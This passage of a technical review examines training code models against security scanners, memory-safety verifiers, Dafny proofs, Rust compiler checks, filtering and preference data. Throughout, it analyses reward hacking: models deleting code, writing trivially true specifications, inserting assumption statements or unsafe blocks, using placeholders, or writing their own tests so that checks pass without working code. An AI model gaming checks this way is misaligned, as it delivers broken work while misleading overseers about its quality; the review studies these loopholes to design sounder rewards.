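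Sijwali and Saha don't claim that the training improved security. A simple pattern counter they used for debugging found more suspicious code in the best version. They think this was because its programs were longer and more varied, which is plausible, but it also means the perfect Bandit score can't rule out a change in security.

### What each reward would give the same program

The table compares the rewards for an empty or do-nothing program, a correct program with a security flaw, and a small patch that removes the flaw. For SecCoderX, it uses the ten-line example from earlier.

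| Design | Does nothing | Correct but flagged | Correct, with a small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCoderX | −3, or 6 if padded with comments | 2 | 7.6 |
| PurpCode, security prompt | 1, or 0.8 for a refusal | 0 | 1 |
| PurpCode, programming prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SRCode, teacher's terms only | 0 | Bonus for secure tokens, minus a penalty | Bonus for secure tokens |
| SecureCodeRL | 0.64 | At least 0.60 | 1 |

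Giving function more weight than security doesn't guarantee that a working program earns more than a useless one if programs can get partial credit for function. SecureCodeRL gives a correct program with the worst possible security score 0.60. An empty file gets 0.64 because it parses, runs and has no security findings, and a program that prints a wrong answer gets 0.76 if Bandit finds nothing.

A small logic error is harder to catch than an empty program. Suppose the patch removes the security flaw but also makes the function skip the last item in a list. SecCoderX would still give the patch about 7.6, and PurpCode would give it 1 on a security prompt. The teacher's terms in SRCode wouldn't change unless the error created a new vulnerability. Only a test or a reader who knows what the function should do could catch the error. SecureCodeRL's is the only one of these rewards that runs tests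 on the same program it checks for security.

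## Memory-safety verifiers and the Rust compiler as training signals

A memory-safety verifier tries to prove that a program has no memory-safety flaws, whereas the scanners and judges in these experiments look for signs of a flaw. When the verifier finds a flaw, it can show exactly how the program goes wrong. Its verdict should therefore be a more reliable reward than a scanner's, although a verifier still accepts a program that does nothing.

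### Three verdicts on one C function

This C program should store the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

```c
int squares[4];

void fill_squares(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
        squares[i] = i * i;
}

int main(void) {
    fill_squares();
    return 0;
}
```

The array has positions 0 to 3, but the loop runs five times, and its last pass writes to position 4. In C, that write can silently overwrite whatever lies next to the array in memory.

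ESBMC unrolls the loop into separate steps and combines them with the safety rule in a logical formula, which has a solution only if some execution breaks the rule. Here the formula has a solution with `i` equal to 4, which ESBMC prints as a counterexample. The table shows the verdict for this program and two changed versions, assuming ESBMC unrolls the loop completely.

| Version | ESBMC's verdict | Safety-only reward | Stores the squares? |
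|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Failed: array bounds violated | 0 | Yes, but also writes past the end |
| Loop condition changed to `i < 4` | Successful | 1 | Yes |
| Body of `fill_squares` deleted | Successful | 1 | No |

ESBMC also checks user-written assertions, so a developer could add `assert(squares[3] == 9)` at the end of `main`. The version with no body would then fail, because C initializes global arrays to zero. But the assertion is a small specification for this particular task, and generic checks are supposed to make such specifications unnecessary. It is also weak, since a body that only sets `squares[3]` to 9 would pass.

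ESBMC can also return "unknown" when it runs out of time. The developer must then score that result as a failure, which favours programs simple enough to check, or as a pass, which favours programs too complicated to check. Loop bounds require a similar choice, because a search that follows this loop only once never reaches the bad write.

Many C functions receive an array from their caller as a pointer, and whether they are safe depends on how much memory the caller has set aside. The function's code doesn't specify this amount, so someone has to state it in an annotation for the verifier. *CNnotator* (Byrnes, 2026) had language models write such annotations for small and medium-sized C programs and checked them with CN, a tool that both tests and verifies C. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on the first attempt 90% of the time and GPT-4o 65% of the time, so models could supply much of the missing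 information. But in training, a model that writes its own annotations could make the proof easier by requiring more memory than real callers provide.

### Labels and repair advice

Researchers have mostly used these verdicts to label programs and guide repairs. In 2023, Tihanyi and colleagues ran ESBMC on their GPT-3.5 programs, with limits of 30 seconds per program and one pass through each loop. ESBMC found violations in 57,389 of the 106,139 programs it examined, or 54%. The published count combines "successful" and "unknown" programs, so it doesn't show how often a reward would have had to handle an unknown. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) also used ESBMC as its main tool for comparing code from several models.

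Tihanyi and colleagues' counts suggest what a model would learn from such a reward. Of the 197,800 violations, 45% were buffer overflows in `scanf` or `fscanf`, the C functions that read formatted input. Another 12% were arithmetic overflows, which are not memory errors in themselves. A model could earn much of the reward by limiting how much text its programs read, which would be a real improvement. It could also write programs that use fixed values instead of reading input, and these would also pass ESBMC.

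The same data could supply preference labels. The prompts combined 200 topics with 100 styles, so each combination has more than five programs on average. A developer could pair a clean program with a flagged one for the same prompt and train a model to prefer the clean one. Tihanyi and colleagues suggested using their dataset for training but did not train a model on it.

For repair, a verifier's counterexample is more useful than its verdict. In *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024) automatically made small changes to 505 neural networks written in C, producing about 81,000 programs. When ESBMC found a memory error, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the program and ESBMC's output and asked for a repair. They found that the model could repair this code, but only reached an acceptable level with very specific prompts.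 They assessed whether an answer was relevant to the task separately from whether the repair succeeded. A reward would need a similar distinction, since a model can satisfy ESBMC by deleting the faulty function.

Wang and Sun's *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) presents VeriGen-C, a system that prompts a language model to write both a C program and a contract stating what the program must do. Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, then tries to prove that the program meets the contract, and the system uses any failure to guide a revision. After a successful proof, a further step rejects contracts that contain almost nothing from the original request. Compared with a single attempt, VeriGen-C raised the share of tasks that passed both the proof and this step from 5.5% to 44.5% on one benchmark, 44.3% to 80.0% on another and 6.5% to 58.7% on a third. These gains came from prompting,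 without training the model.

*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey co-written by the tool's lead developer, highlights three uses with language models: repairing flaws, writing loop invariants (facts that hold on every pass through a loop) and translating specifications. It also describes k-induction, a technique in ESBMC that can prove a loop safe for any number of passes, rather than only up to a fixed bound.

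No published experiment seems to have trained a code model with a memory-safety verifier as the only source of reward. Searches in October 2026 found none that used ESBMC, CBMC (a similar checker for C), Kani (one for Rust) or Miri (an interpreter that detects memory errors in Rust programs). They also found none that used sanitizers, which add similar run-time checks to compiled programs, or that used verdicts from such tools for preference training. The searches did not include Frama-C or Infer (a static analyzer that can find memory errors) by name, so the conclusion is less certain for those two.

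Verification time may be one reason. If each training step uses 64 prompts with eight programs per prompt, and 32 programs are checked at once, checking all 512 could take eight minutes with a 30-second limit per program, or 80 minutes with the 300-second limit that Charalambous and colleagues used. PurpCode's scanner handled thousands of programs in under a minute.

A developer would also have to decide which tool to trust. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared ESBMC with sanitizers on C++ programs and found that both approaches flagged only about 7% of the programs that at least one of them flagged. ESBMC considers every input up to its loop bound, while a sanitizer detects errors only on the paths that a test runs. A model trained on only one tool's verdicts could keep writing many of the flaws that the other tool finds.

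### Training against full specifications

Other experiments have rewarded models for proving that programs meet a full specification, often in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny function can have preconditions, which its inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which must be true when it finishes. For `fill_squares`, a postcondition could require each position `i` to contain `i * i`, and a function with no body would fail it. The verifier breaks the specification into proof obligations and adds others for safety, such as staying within array bounds.

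A specification prevents this kind of deletion, but a model that can edit the specification may weaken it. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model was given Dafny code and rewarded for writing specifications that the verifier could prove. It learned to write weak ones that were trivially true of the code. The researchers then added a reward for specifications that required no more of the inputs than a reference specification did and guaranteed at least as much about the result. This fix requires a good reference specification for every training program.

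Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the model the specification and do not allow it to change. The model has up to 20 turns to write a program and its proof, run the verifier and revise its work. An audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for statements that tell the verifier to assume something without proof. The reward ranks the possible outcomes in this order:

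| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or less |

ESBMC would need a similar audit, because a C program can include statements that make it assume a condition. If that condition can never be true, ESBMC would miss every flaw after the statement. Charalambous and colleagues removed such assumption statements from their starting programs before checking memory safety.

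Ma and colleagues score a partial proof by finding the share of obligations that the program meets in each category, such as postconditions or safety, and taking a weighted average of those shares. They count the required obligations before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety 0.5.

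Even this reward can slightly favour empty code. Suppose the reward for a task counts three postconditions and two safety obligations. An empty function that fails every postcondition but makes no unsafe access scores 0.33, while a serious attempt that also fails every postcondition and makes one unsafe access scores 0.17. In a group containing only programs like these, GRPO would reinforce the empty ones. But a complete proof scores 3, so this incentive matters only while the model never gets close to a complete proof.

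Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. The table shows how often its final submission passed both the verifier and the audit on test tasks:

| Training | Writes only the proof | Writes code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward only for a complete proof | 75.2% | 71.0% |
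| Reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference when the model wrote only the proof, but added 22.5 points when it also wrote the code. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every attempt fails, where only partial credit provides a training signal. They chose the best version of each trained model by its score on the test tasks, which probably makes the trained models' scores somewhat too high. Because they did this for all the trained models, it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result also depends partly on a second model, trained only to write proofs, which helped complete the submissions. Without it, the score was 88.7%.

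A memory-safety verdict would probably be less sparse than this pass/fail reward. ESBMC found no violation within its limits in nearly half of Tihanyi and colleagues' programs, so most groups of eight would contain both passes and failures.

Full specifications take a lot of work to write. The median specification was 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, a second benchmark that Ma and colleagues used. Each SWE-Proof task pairs a real issue from a Python project with a specification to prove and a small program that models the required behaviour. The share of these programs that the 35-billion-parameter model proved rose from 56.3% to 100%, although the published percentages are consistent with as few as 16 test tasks.

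A model can also complete the proof for the small program without fixing the project. In a separate experiment, the model had to submit both a proof and a patch for the real code, and hidden tests checked the patch. Before training, it completed the proof for 76.1% of issues but fixed only 59.6%, so for at least 16.5% of issues a valid proof came with a patch that failed. Training raised the share it fixed to 72.5%, but the reward included the hidden tests, so the gain can't be attributed to the proofs alone.

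A reliable verifier doesn't prevent overfitting either. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), another experiment with Dafny, the average reward reached 0.752 on the training problems. On held-out problems it peaked at 0.581 and fell to 0.539 by the end of training.

### Rust's compiler and the "unsafe" exit

The model that Ma and colleagues trained on Dafny also got better at writing verified Rust, which its verifier training did not include. Its success rate on a set of simple functions rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. Those tasks used a separate verifier, Verus, but the ordinary Rust compiler already enforces strong memory-safety rules. This makes Rust the most practical language for a memory-safety reward, since compiling takes much less computation than searching for a proof.

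The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might, for example, use memory after freeing it. It handles most array accesses differently, by adding a check that runs with the program. This Rust function makes the same mistake as the C one:

```rust
fn fill_squares(squares: &mut [usize; 4]) {
    for i in 0..=4 {
        squares[i] = i * i;
    }
}
```

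The function compiles, so it would earn a full compile reward, but it stops with an error on the fifth pass. The memory outside the array is safe, but the function doesn't work.

Rust also lets programmers mark a block `unsafe` when they need operations that the compiler can't check, such as calling C code or writing through a raw pointer. This replacement for the third line compiles too, and it brings back the out-of-bounds write:

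```rust
unsafe { *squares.as_mut_ptr().add(i) = i * i; }
```

A developer can close this loophole with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks in the model's own code, but the model can then no longer solve tasks that need one. The model can also still write a trivial program using `todo!()`, a placeholder that compiles as the body of almost any function and crashes when the program calls it.

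Penalising each unsafe block is a milder option, but a model could reduce the count by merging several blocks into a large one, which would leave more code outside the compiler's protection. Counting files that contain unsafe blocks has a similar weakness, because a model could move all its unsafe code into one file.

Rust has convenient tools for such rewards. *Training a Rust 1.5B Coder LM with Reinforcement Learning (GRPO)*, a post from the company Oxen.ai, cites access to the compiler and to Cargo, Rust's build tool, as the reason for choosing Rust. Cargo can also run tests and Clippy, a static analyzer that warns about likely bugs, inefficiency and poor style. *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (2023) uses 346 Clippy errors collected from popular Rust packages to evaluate whether its repair tool can handle more than compiler errors.

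C-to-Rust translation is a natural use for these rewards because its purpose is usually memory safety. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model with GRPO and two rewards. One is −1 if the translation passes no tests and otherwise equals the share of tests it passes. The other comes from a learned judge that scores the model's reasoning and translation. The test reward gives no separate credit for compiling, unlike the graded scales in earlier experiments, and it does not penalise unsafe code. A translation that passes every test could therefore earn the full test reward even if all its code is in unsafe blocks. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) applies reinforcement methods to translating whole repositories.

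We found no results that separate the effect of rewarding Rust compilation, Clippy results or fewer unsafe blocks from that of rewarding passing tests. We therefore don't know how much correctness a model would lose if it trained on these checks alone. The closest evidence is the C++ repair experiment, where a model rewarded for code that compiles learned to delete code. A Rust model could do the same, since deleting code would remove unsafe blocks as well as compiler errors.

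### What the checks miss in C-to-Rust migration

Coding agents already use these checks while translating C projects. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces RustPrint, a system whose agents compile their code, run a detector for unsafe blocks and revise the code. They later translate the project's tests and use the failures to fix remaining bugs. RustPrint uses existing models and doesn't train them on these checks, so the results show what the checks measure but not what a model would learn from them.

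Le-Anh and colleagues compared five methods on eight C projects of 11,000 to 84,000 lines. The table gives the results for RustPrint, Self-Repair and EvoC2Rust with GPT-5.4. It also includes Claude Code, a coding agent, and C2Rust, a conventional program that translates C line by line. A language model estimated "Features kept" from documentation for the original and translated projects.

| Method | Projects that compile | Files without unsafe blocks | Features kept | Tests passed |
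|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 8 of 8 | 0% | – | – |
| Self-Repair | 0 of 8 | 97.7% | – | – |
| EvoC2Rust | 0 of 8 | 96.7% | – | – |
| Claude Code | 8 of 8 | 91.1% | 48.9% | 79.9% |
| RustPrint | 8 of 8 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 98.7% |

C2Rust would earn a perfect reward for compiling, yet every file it produced contained unsafe code. Conversely, a reward for files without unsafe blocks would rank Self-Repair's output above Claude Code's, even though none of Self-Repair's projects compiled.

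Claude Code did well on both checks, but the language model estimated that it kept only about half the features. That estimate probably favours RustPrint, whose agents revise their code by comparing the same kind of documentation. RustPrint also did better on the tests, but by a smaller margin.

The test results also depend on which system translated the tests. Each system translated its own set from the original project and tended to leave out tests for features its translation lacked. Claude Code's translations passed 93.5% of its own tests on average, but only 66.2% of RustPrint's. If a model in training could write the tests that determine its reward, it could hide missing features in the same way.

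## Filtering and fine-tuning on code that passes a check

A model can learn to exploit a check only if the check scores what the model writes during training. Filtering avoids this because the developer runs the check once, on a fixed collection of programs, before training begins.

If empty files make up 1% of the collection and half of the collection passes, they make up 2% of the training set, and training does not increase that share. Under reinforcement learning, the share can keep growing, as deletion did in the C++ repair experiment. Repeated filtering restores some of this risk because each round starts from programs that the previous round favoured, much as in Ray's search for checker errors.

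Unsafe code that the checker misses stays in the training set after filtering, so fine-tuning teaches the model to copy it.

Filtering can also teach a model new skills, because the programs may come from people or a stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts.

### Easy tasks and short programs

The programs that pass a filter are a biased sample of those that went in. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs of 10 lines each for an easy task and 1,000 programs of 100 lines each for a hard task, and the checker has a 2% chance of flagging each line. Suppose a program's chance of working depends only on the task, not on whether the checker flags it.

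| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Programs that pass the check | 817 | 133 |
| Share of the training set | 86% | 14% |
| Share that work, before and after filtering | 80% | 30% |

In the pooled collection, the share of working programs rises from 55% to 73%, although the filter did not favour working programs on either task. The average length falls from 55 lines to about 23. The bias toward the easy task is milder if training gives every token equal weight, as it often does. The hard task supplied 91% of the lines before filtering and still supplies 62% afterwards.

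Even if a developer keeps the same number of passing programs for each task, tasks with no passing programs still drop out. Security filters probably add another bias, because a function that only does arithmetic rarely triggers a security rule, while one that handles web requests or database queries often can. The filtered set may therefore contain fewer examples of code where security matters most.

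### Cleaning data before training

The largest experiments filter code that people wrote. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) built a Python dataset called SwallowCode from a public collection of about 41 million files. They discarded files that Python's compiler rejected, which removed about 10%. They then discarded files that scored below 7 out of 10 on Pylint after an extra deduction for wordy comments, which removed another 34%. Finally, a 70-billion-parameter language model rewrote the remaining files, first for style and then to make them efficient and self-contained.

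To test each stage, they continued the training of Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, for 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code. Only the code differed between runs. Because there was more code than the runs needed, filtering changed which code the model trained on without reducing the amount. The table gives the share of problems solved at the end of training:

| Code used in training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
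|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Compiles | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Compiles and passes Pylint | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| The same, rewritten for style | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| Rewritten again to be efficient and self-contained | 54.0% | 48.1% |

The two filters together added 2.6 points on HumanEval (about four problems) and 1.8 on HumanEval+ (about three). These gains are close to the noise, since scores often moved by one or two points between checkpoints of the same run. After 10 billion tokens, the model trained on Pylint-filtered code scored lower on HumanEval+ than the one trained on unfiltered code. So the filters did not visibly harm functional correctness and may have improved it a little. Rewriting the code helped far more, though some of that gain may come from imitating a much larger model.

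Code that passed Pylint also still had many problems. After the style rewrite, the trained models still generated code that imported nonexistent libraries, as well as trivial snippets that only printed constants.

The style rewrite lowered MBPP scores by about 10 points because the model had learned to give functions conventional Python names. When a task called for `is_Power_Of_Two`, the model could write the function under a lower-case name, and the tests then failed to find it. Fujii and colleagues concluded that MBPP was unsuitable and dropped it. That is reasonable for measuring programming ability, but a style rule that looks harmless can still reduce functional correctness, because a user whose other code calls the function by its original name would also get an error.

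This experiment graded code with unit tests, not Pylint, and did not measure safety. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of filtering on how often a model writes flagged code. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions and ran Semgrep, a pattern-matching analyzer, with 686 rules, most of them about security. Semgrep flagged 5.0% of the functions and found syntax errors in another 0.8%. They fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on all the functions and another on only the clean ones. Each copy then wrote about 551,000 functions.

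Filtering cut the share of flagged functions from 5.85% to 2.16%. The second model's fine-tuning set contained no flagged code, but the model still wrote some, probably because of patterns it learned in its original training.

The effect on security was weaker than the overall figure suggests. Improta and colleagues published the total number of warnings and the percentage of each type, which give these approximate counts:

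| Type of warning | Trained on everything | Trained on clean functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Most of the improvement came from faults such as useless `if` statements and missing parentheses. Security warnings fell by a little under half.

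The two models performed about equally well on HumanEval, solving 51% and 50% of its problems, up from 39% before fine-tuning. But those problems are separate from the 551,000 functions, which had no tests, so the joint pass rate is unknown. The closest evidence on those functions is that each model exactly reproduced the original code 11% of the time. Trivial programs were less of a danger than usual because the researchers had removed placeholder functions from both training sets.

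Semgrep was both the filter and the grader. The researchers checked 400 of its warnings by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, but they did not look for flaws Semgrep had missed. Even a correct warning may not matter much. In one of their examples, where the task is to hash a vehicle's listing number, the first model used MD5, which Semgrep flags as a weak algorithm, and the second used SHA-256. If the hash is only a label, the change adds no security, and the new values would not match any MD5 hashes the user had already stored.

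### Curated fixes and general coding data

Other researchers have trained models on smaller datasets that deal only with security. SVEN (2023) uses hand-checked pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixes. It leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a short prefix, a set of extra numbers that steers the model towards secure or vulnerable code, as the user chooses. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced SafeCoder, which automatically collects fixes from open-source projects and fine-tunes the model on them.

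These methods provide little evidence about safety-only rewards, because they train on fixes that developers accepted into real projects. Such fixes usually had to keep the project working, whereas code can pass a safety scan without working.

Even so, SafeCoder combines its security examples with ordinary instruction tuning. Security fixes are few and narrow, but training on them changes parameters that affect every other task. A model trained only on these fixes can forget how to do ordinary programming, so the general examples continue to train it to write code that does what the user asked.

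In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 710 pairs from SVEN's data, without general examples, to edit small parts of several models directly. The edits often raised the share of secure programs by 15–25% but made the models worse at HumanEval. The researchers then added tuning on functional code to the best editing method, and a term that protected the security edits. Across eight models, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the output, and largely preserved the security gains.

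The evaluation graded security with CodeQL, which was not used to select the training pairs. The main results measured functional correctness and security on different programs, but the improved method also did better on CodeGuard+, which requires the same program to be both correct and secure. The main security score leaves out duplicates and programs that don't compile, so a model that wrote five distinct programs that passed the CodeQL check and 20 that didn't compile would score 100%.

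### Repairs that a scanner approves

Curated fixes are scarce. Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) report in *HexaCoder* that SafeCoder's data had only 13 C or C++ examples of writing outside an array, and they made their own examples instead. They started with 2,042 programs, written by other language models, in which CodeQL had found flaws. They gave GPT-4 each program, CodeQL's report and a hint about how to fix that type of flaw, then kept the repair if CodeQL found no flaws in it. This left 1,776 repaired programs.

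The filter kept about 93% of the Python programs but only 69% of those in C and C++, so the C and C++ share of the programs fell from 26% to 20%. Pass rates also varied by type of flaw. In a smaller test with 30 programs for each type, repairs passed CodeQL 93% of the time for code injection and 73% for flaws involving operating system commands.

A clean CodeQL result was the only requirement, so a repair could enter the training set even if it broke the program. One published example is a C function that reads a number and doubles it. The repaired version shuts down the program if the result would be too large. That prevents the overflow, but an error message might have suited the calling code better.

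HexaCoder's training loss, which it takes from SVEN and SafeCoder, limits the damage from bad repairs:

```
loss = − sum over tokens of [mask × log(probability of the token)]
```

The mask is 1 for tokens that the repair inserted or replaced and 0 for all others, so the model learns the new bounds check without also learning to imitate the code around it. Usefully, the model also learns nothing from a repair that only deletes code, because there are no inserted or replaced tokens and every term is zero. However, it would still learn from a repair that replaces a function's body with a placeholder.

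Hajipour and colleagues report up to 85% fewer vulnerable programs than their baselines, while largely preserving functional correctness on HumanEval. The 85% is a best case and includes the effect of a change to how the model generates code, in which it first adds any libraries it may need and then writes the program. CodeQL was also used to grade the results, so the figure would not reflect flaws that CodeQL misses. Function and security were again measured on different programs, so a broken program with no security flaws counts as an improvement in security. A joint measure such as Secure-Pass@k, used in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), would avoid this problem.

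The Secure-Instruct method (Li, 2025) screens synthetic training examples with both SonarQube and CodeQL. Using both scanners should leave fewer flaws than using either alone, but any flaw that both miss still gets through.

### Training on preferences

Filtering throws away the flagged programs. Preference training uses them as examples of what not to write. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour one over the other:

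```
loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred program)
                 − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected program)])
```

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to each change. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred program's probability to the rejected one's rises. Doubling the preferred program's probability and halving the rejected one's multiplies this ratio by four, but so does halving the preferred program's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth. In the second case the model writes both programs less often, and the lost probability goes to programs outside the pair, which the checker may never have examined. Unlike plain filtering, DPO on a fixed set of pairs can therefore push the model towards code that appears nowhere in the training set, although it doesn't search for high-scoring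 programs.

ProSec invents programming tasks that are likely to lead to particular flaws, then samples vulnerable programs and fixes for them from the model it will train. The resulting pairs therefore target mistakes that this model makes. ProSec also samples normal code to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used CWEval but got conflicting results on how well ProSec works.

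In *Tuning LLM in Secure Code Generation*, Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues (2025) used DPO to improve CodePatchLLM, a system built around the Svace analyzer. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on preference pairs from an existing dataset of correct and incorrect programs, rather than on pairs selected with Svace. They did use Svace to grade the results and to help select the tasks for one benchmark, MultiEval, which consists of 376 tasks on which Svace had found errors in a Qwen model's first answer.

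| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, passes the tests | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| HumanEval, no errors found by Svace | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| MultiEval, no errors found by Svace | 69.4% | 75.8% |

The two HumanEval figures describe answers to the same problems, which is unusual among these studies. The paper doesn't give a joint pass rate, but the separate rates imply that it was at most 84.8% before training and at least 84.8% afterwards, so it can't have fallen. The MultiEval gain is harder to trust. Some MultiEval tasks were included because the original model failed them, so a retrained model could do better on this set without being better overall.

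Security did not clearly improve. On prompts in eight languages, the share of vulnerable programs fell in five, stayed the same in Java, and rose in Python and in PHP, where it went from 36.4% to 42.6%. The unweighted average across languages was 36.4% before training and 36.5% after. This isn't surprising, because the pairs taught the model about correct code and not specifically about secure code.

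Shaikhelislamov and colleagues also had models revise their programs using Svace's warnings, with no further training. The share of Mistral-7B's programs in which Svace found no errors rose from 78.1% to 100%, while the share that passed the tests fell from 34.8% to 33.5%. The percentages are consistent with HumanEval's 164 problems, in which case filtering the revised programs with Svace would keep all 164, including 109 that fail the tests.

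### Does filtering cost less function than a safety-only reward?

Filtering large collections of ordinary code reduced functional performance by no more than about a point in any of the experiments, apart from the naming problem that rewriting caused. With a safety-only reward, Yao and colleagues found losses in eight of nine cases, some of them severe. The two sets of results can't be compared fairly, although filtering appears to do much less harm.

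Filtering also changed much less than the safety-only reward did. In Improta and colleagues' experiment, Semgrep removed only about 6% of the data, and the share of generated functions without a warning rose from 94% to 98%. The safety-only reward raised the pass rate of Yao and colleagues' smallest model on APPS+ from 22% to almost 100%. A filter that had to change a model's output that much might do more harm to whether its code works. There was also evidence that the programs in the large collections worked, since people had mostly written them to do something.

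Training on narrow sets of security examples can make a model less useful. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier methods often improved security but substantially reduced usefulness, and the model-editing results suggest the same. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, identifies preserving function as the field's central bottleneck.

None of these studies uses the same checker to train the same model both by fine-tuning and with a reward. The C++ repair experiment comes closest. Fine-tuning on correct repairs increased genuine fixes, while rewarding compilation alone nearly eliminated them. But the correct repairs also contained information about what the code should do, which the compilation reward lacked.

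A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a model on programs sampled from it that pass a scanner, with equal numbers from each task, and train a second copy on the same tasks with the scanner's verdict as its reward. In theory, both copies should move towards the starting model conditioned on passing, so any loss of functionality beyond what conditioning predicts would come from the training method. Filtering would probably lose less, because it doesn't train the model to produce trivial programs more often than they already occur among those that pass.

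## Re-examining the scanners and the code that passed them

Many of the security gains in these experiments were measured with a scanner, sometimes the same one that selected the training data or supplied the reward. Several groups have compared scanner results with those of other scanners, human reviewers, security tests or working attacks. Their findings show how often a clean scan is correct and what kind of code passes.

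### Three scanners on the same programs

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-tested four methods for making model-written code safer. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model. CodeGuard+ and PromSec act only while the model generates code. CodeGuard+ steers each choice of token towards secure code and adds security advice to the prompt. PromSec scans a finished program with a tool such as Bandit, uses a second neural network to rework any flagged code, and has the model turn the result into a new prompt. PromSec repeats this until the scanner flags nothing.

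The researchers tested the methods on five open models, and tried PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o as well. They used 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, which comes with unit tests, and 1,201 from SecCodePLT+, all in Python. Earlier evaluations had usually measured security with CodeQL and function on a separate set of problems. Dai and colleagues ran CodeQL, Bandit, a third scanner called Bearer, and unit tests on the same programs. The table shows the share of BigCodeBench programs that each scanner accepted:

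| Model and method | CodeQL | Bearer | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SafeCoder | 98.8% | 65.4% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, unmodified | 99.0% | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with PromSec | 99.1% | 73.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 99.0% | 64.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o with PromSec | 99.0% | 68.6% | 74.5% |

In the first row, CodeQL flagged about 14 of the 1,140 programs, Bandit about 287 and Bearer about 395. CodeQL also accepted nearly everything from the unmodified models, so no method could show much improvement on it. It would also be a weak reward on these tasks, because about nine in ten groups of eight samples would contain no failure.

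The scanners also flagged different issues. Bearer's most common finding in the first row was weak cryptography (CWE-327), with 200 cases. Bandit reported more findings than CodeQL but missed two types of weak hashing that CodeQL or Bearer detected.

Bearer and Bandit even gave opposite results for the same method. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec lowered the scores of DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral under Bearer but raised them under Bandit, as one would expect if PromSec had adapted the code to Bandit's rules. But on BigCodeBench, PromSec raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores by about nine points under both scanners, so some of its changes also satisfied Bearer.

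### Checking the verdicts by hand

To see which scanners were right, Dai and colleagues inspected a random sample of programs that Mistral had written for SecCodePLT+ after SVEN training. At least two of the researchers examined each vulnerability, and a third settled disagreements. They also asked two large language models to judge the same programs.

The paper gives the sample size as 44, but every row of its results adds up to 42 programs, 21 vulnerable and 21 safe. The version published in 2026, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, still gives 44 in its text without explaining the difference. Two more programs would not change the results much.

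| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught | Safe programs flagged | Vulnerable share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 1 of 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | None accepted |

Half of the sampled programs were vulnerable, as were 44–49% of those that passed any one scanner. Filtering with a single scanner would therefore have made the sample barely safer. Running all three would have helped more, but together they still missed at least seven of the 21 vulnerable programs.

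The language models instead raised false alarms. Llama flagged every program, which makes its verdict useless as a reward. Qwen warned about sensitive data leaking through a log in a program that kept no log.

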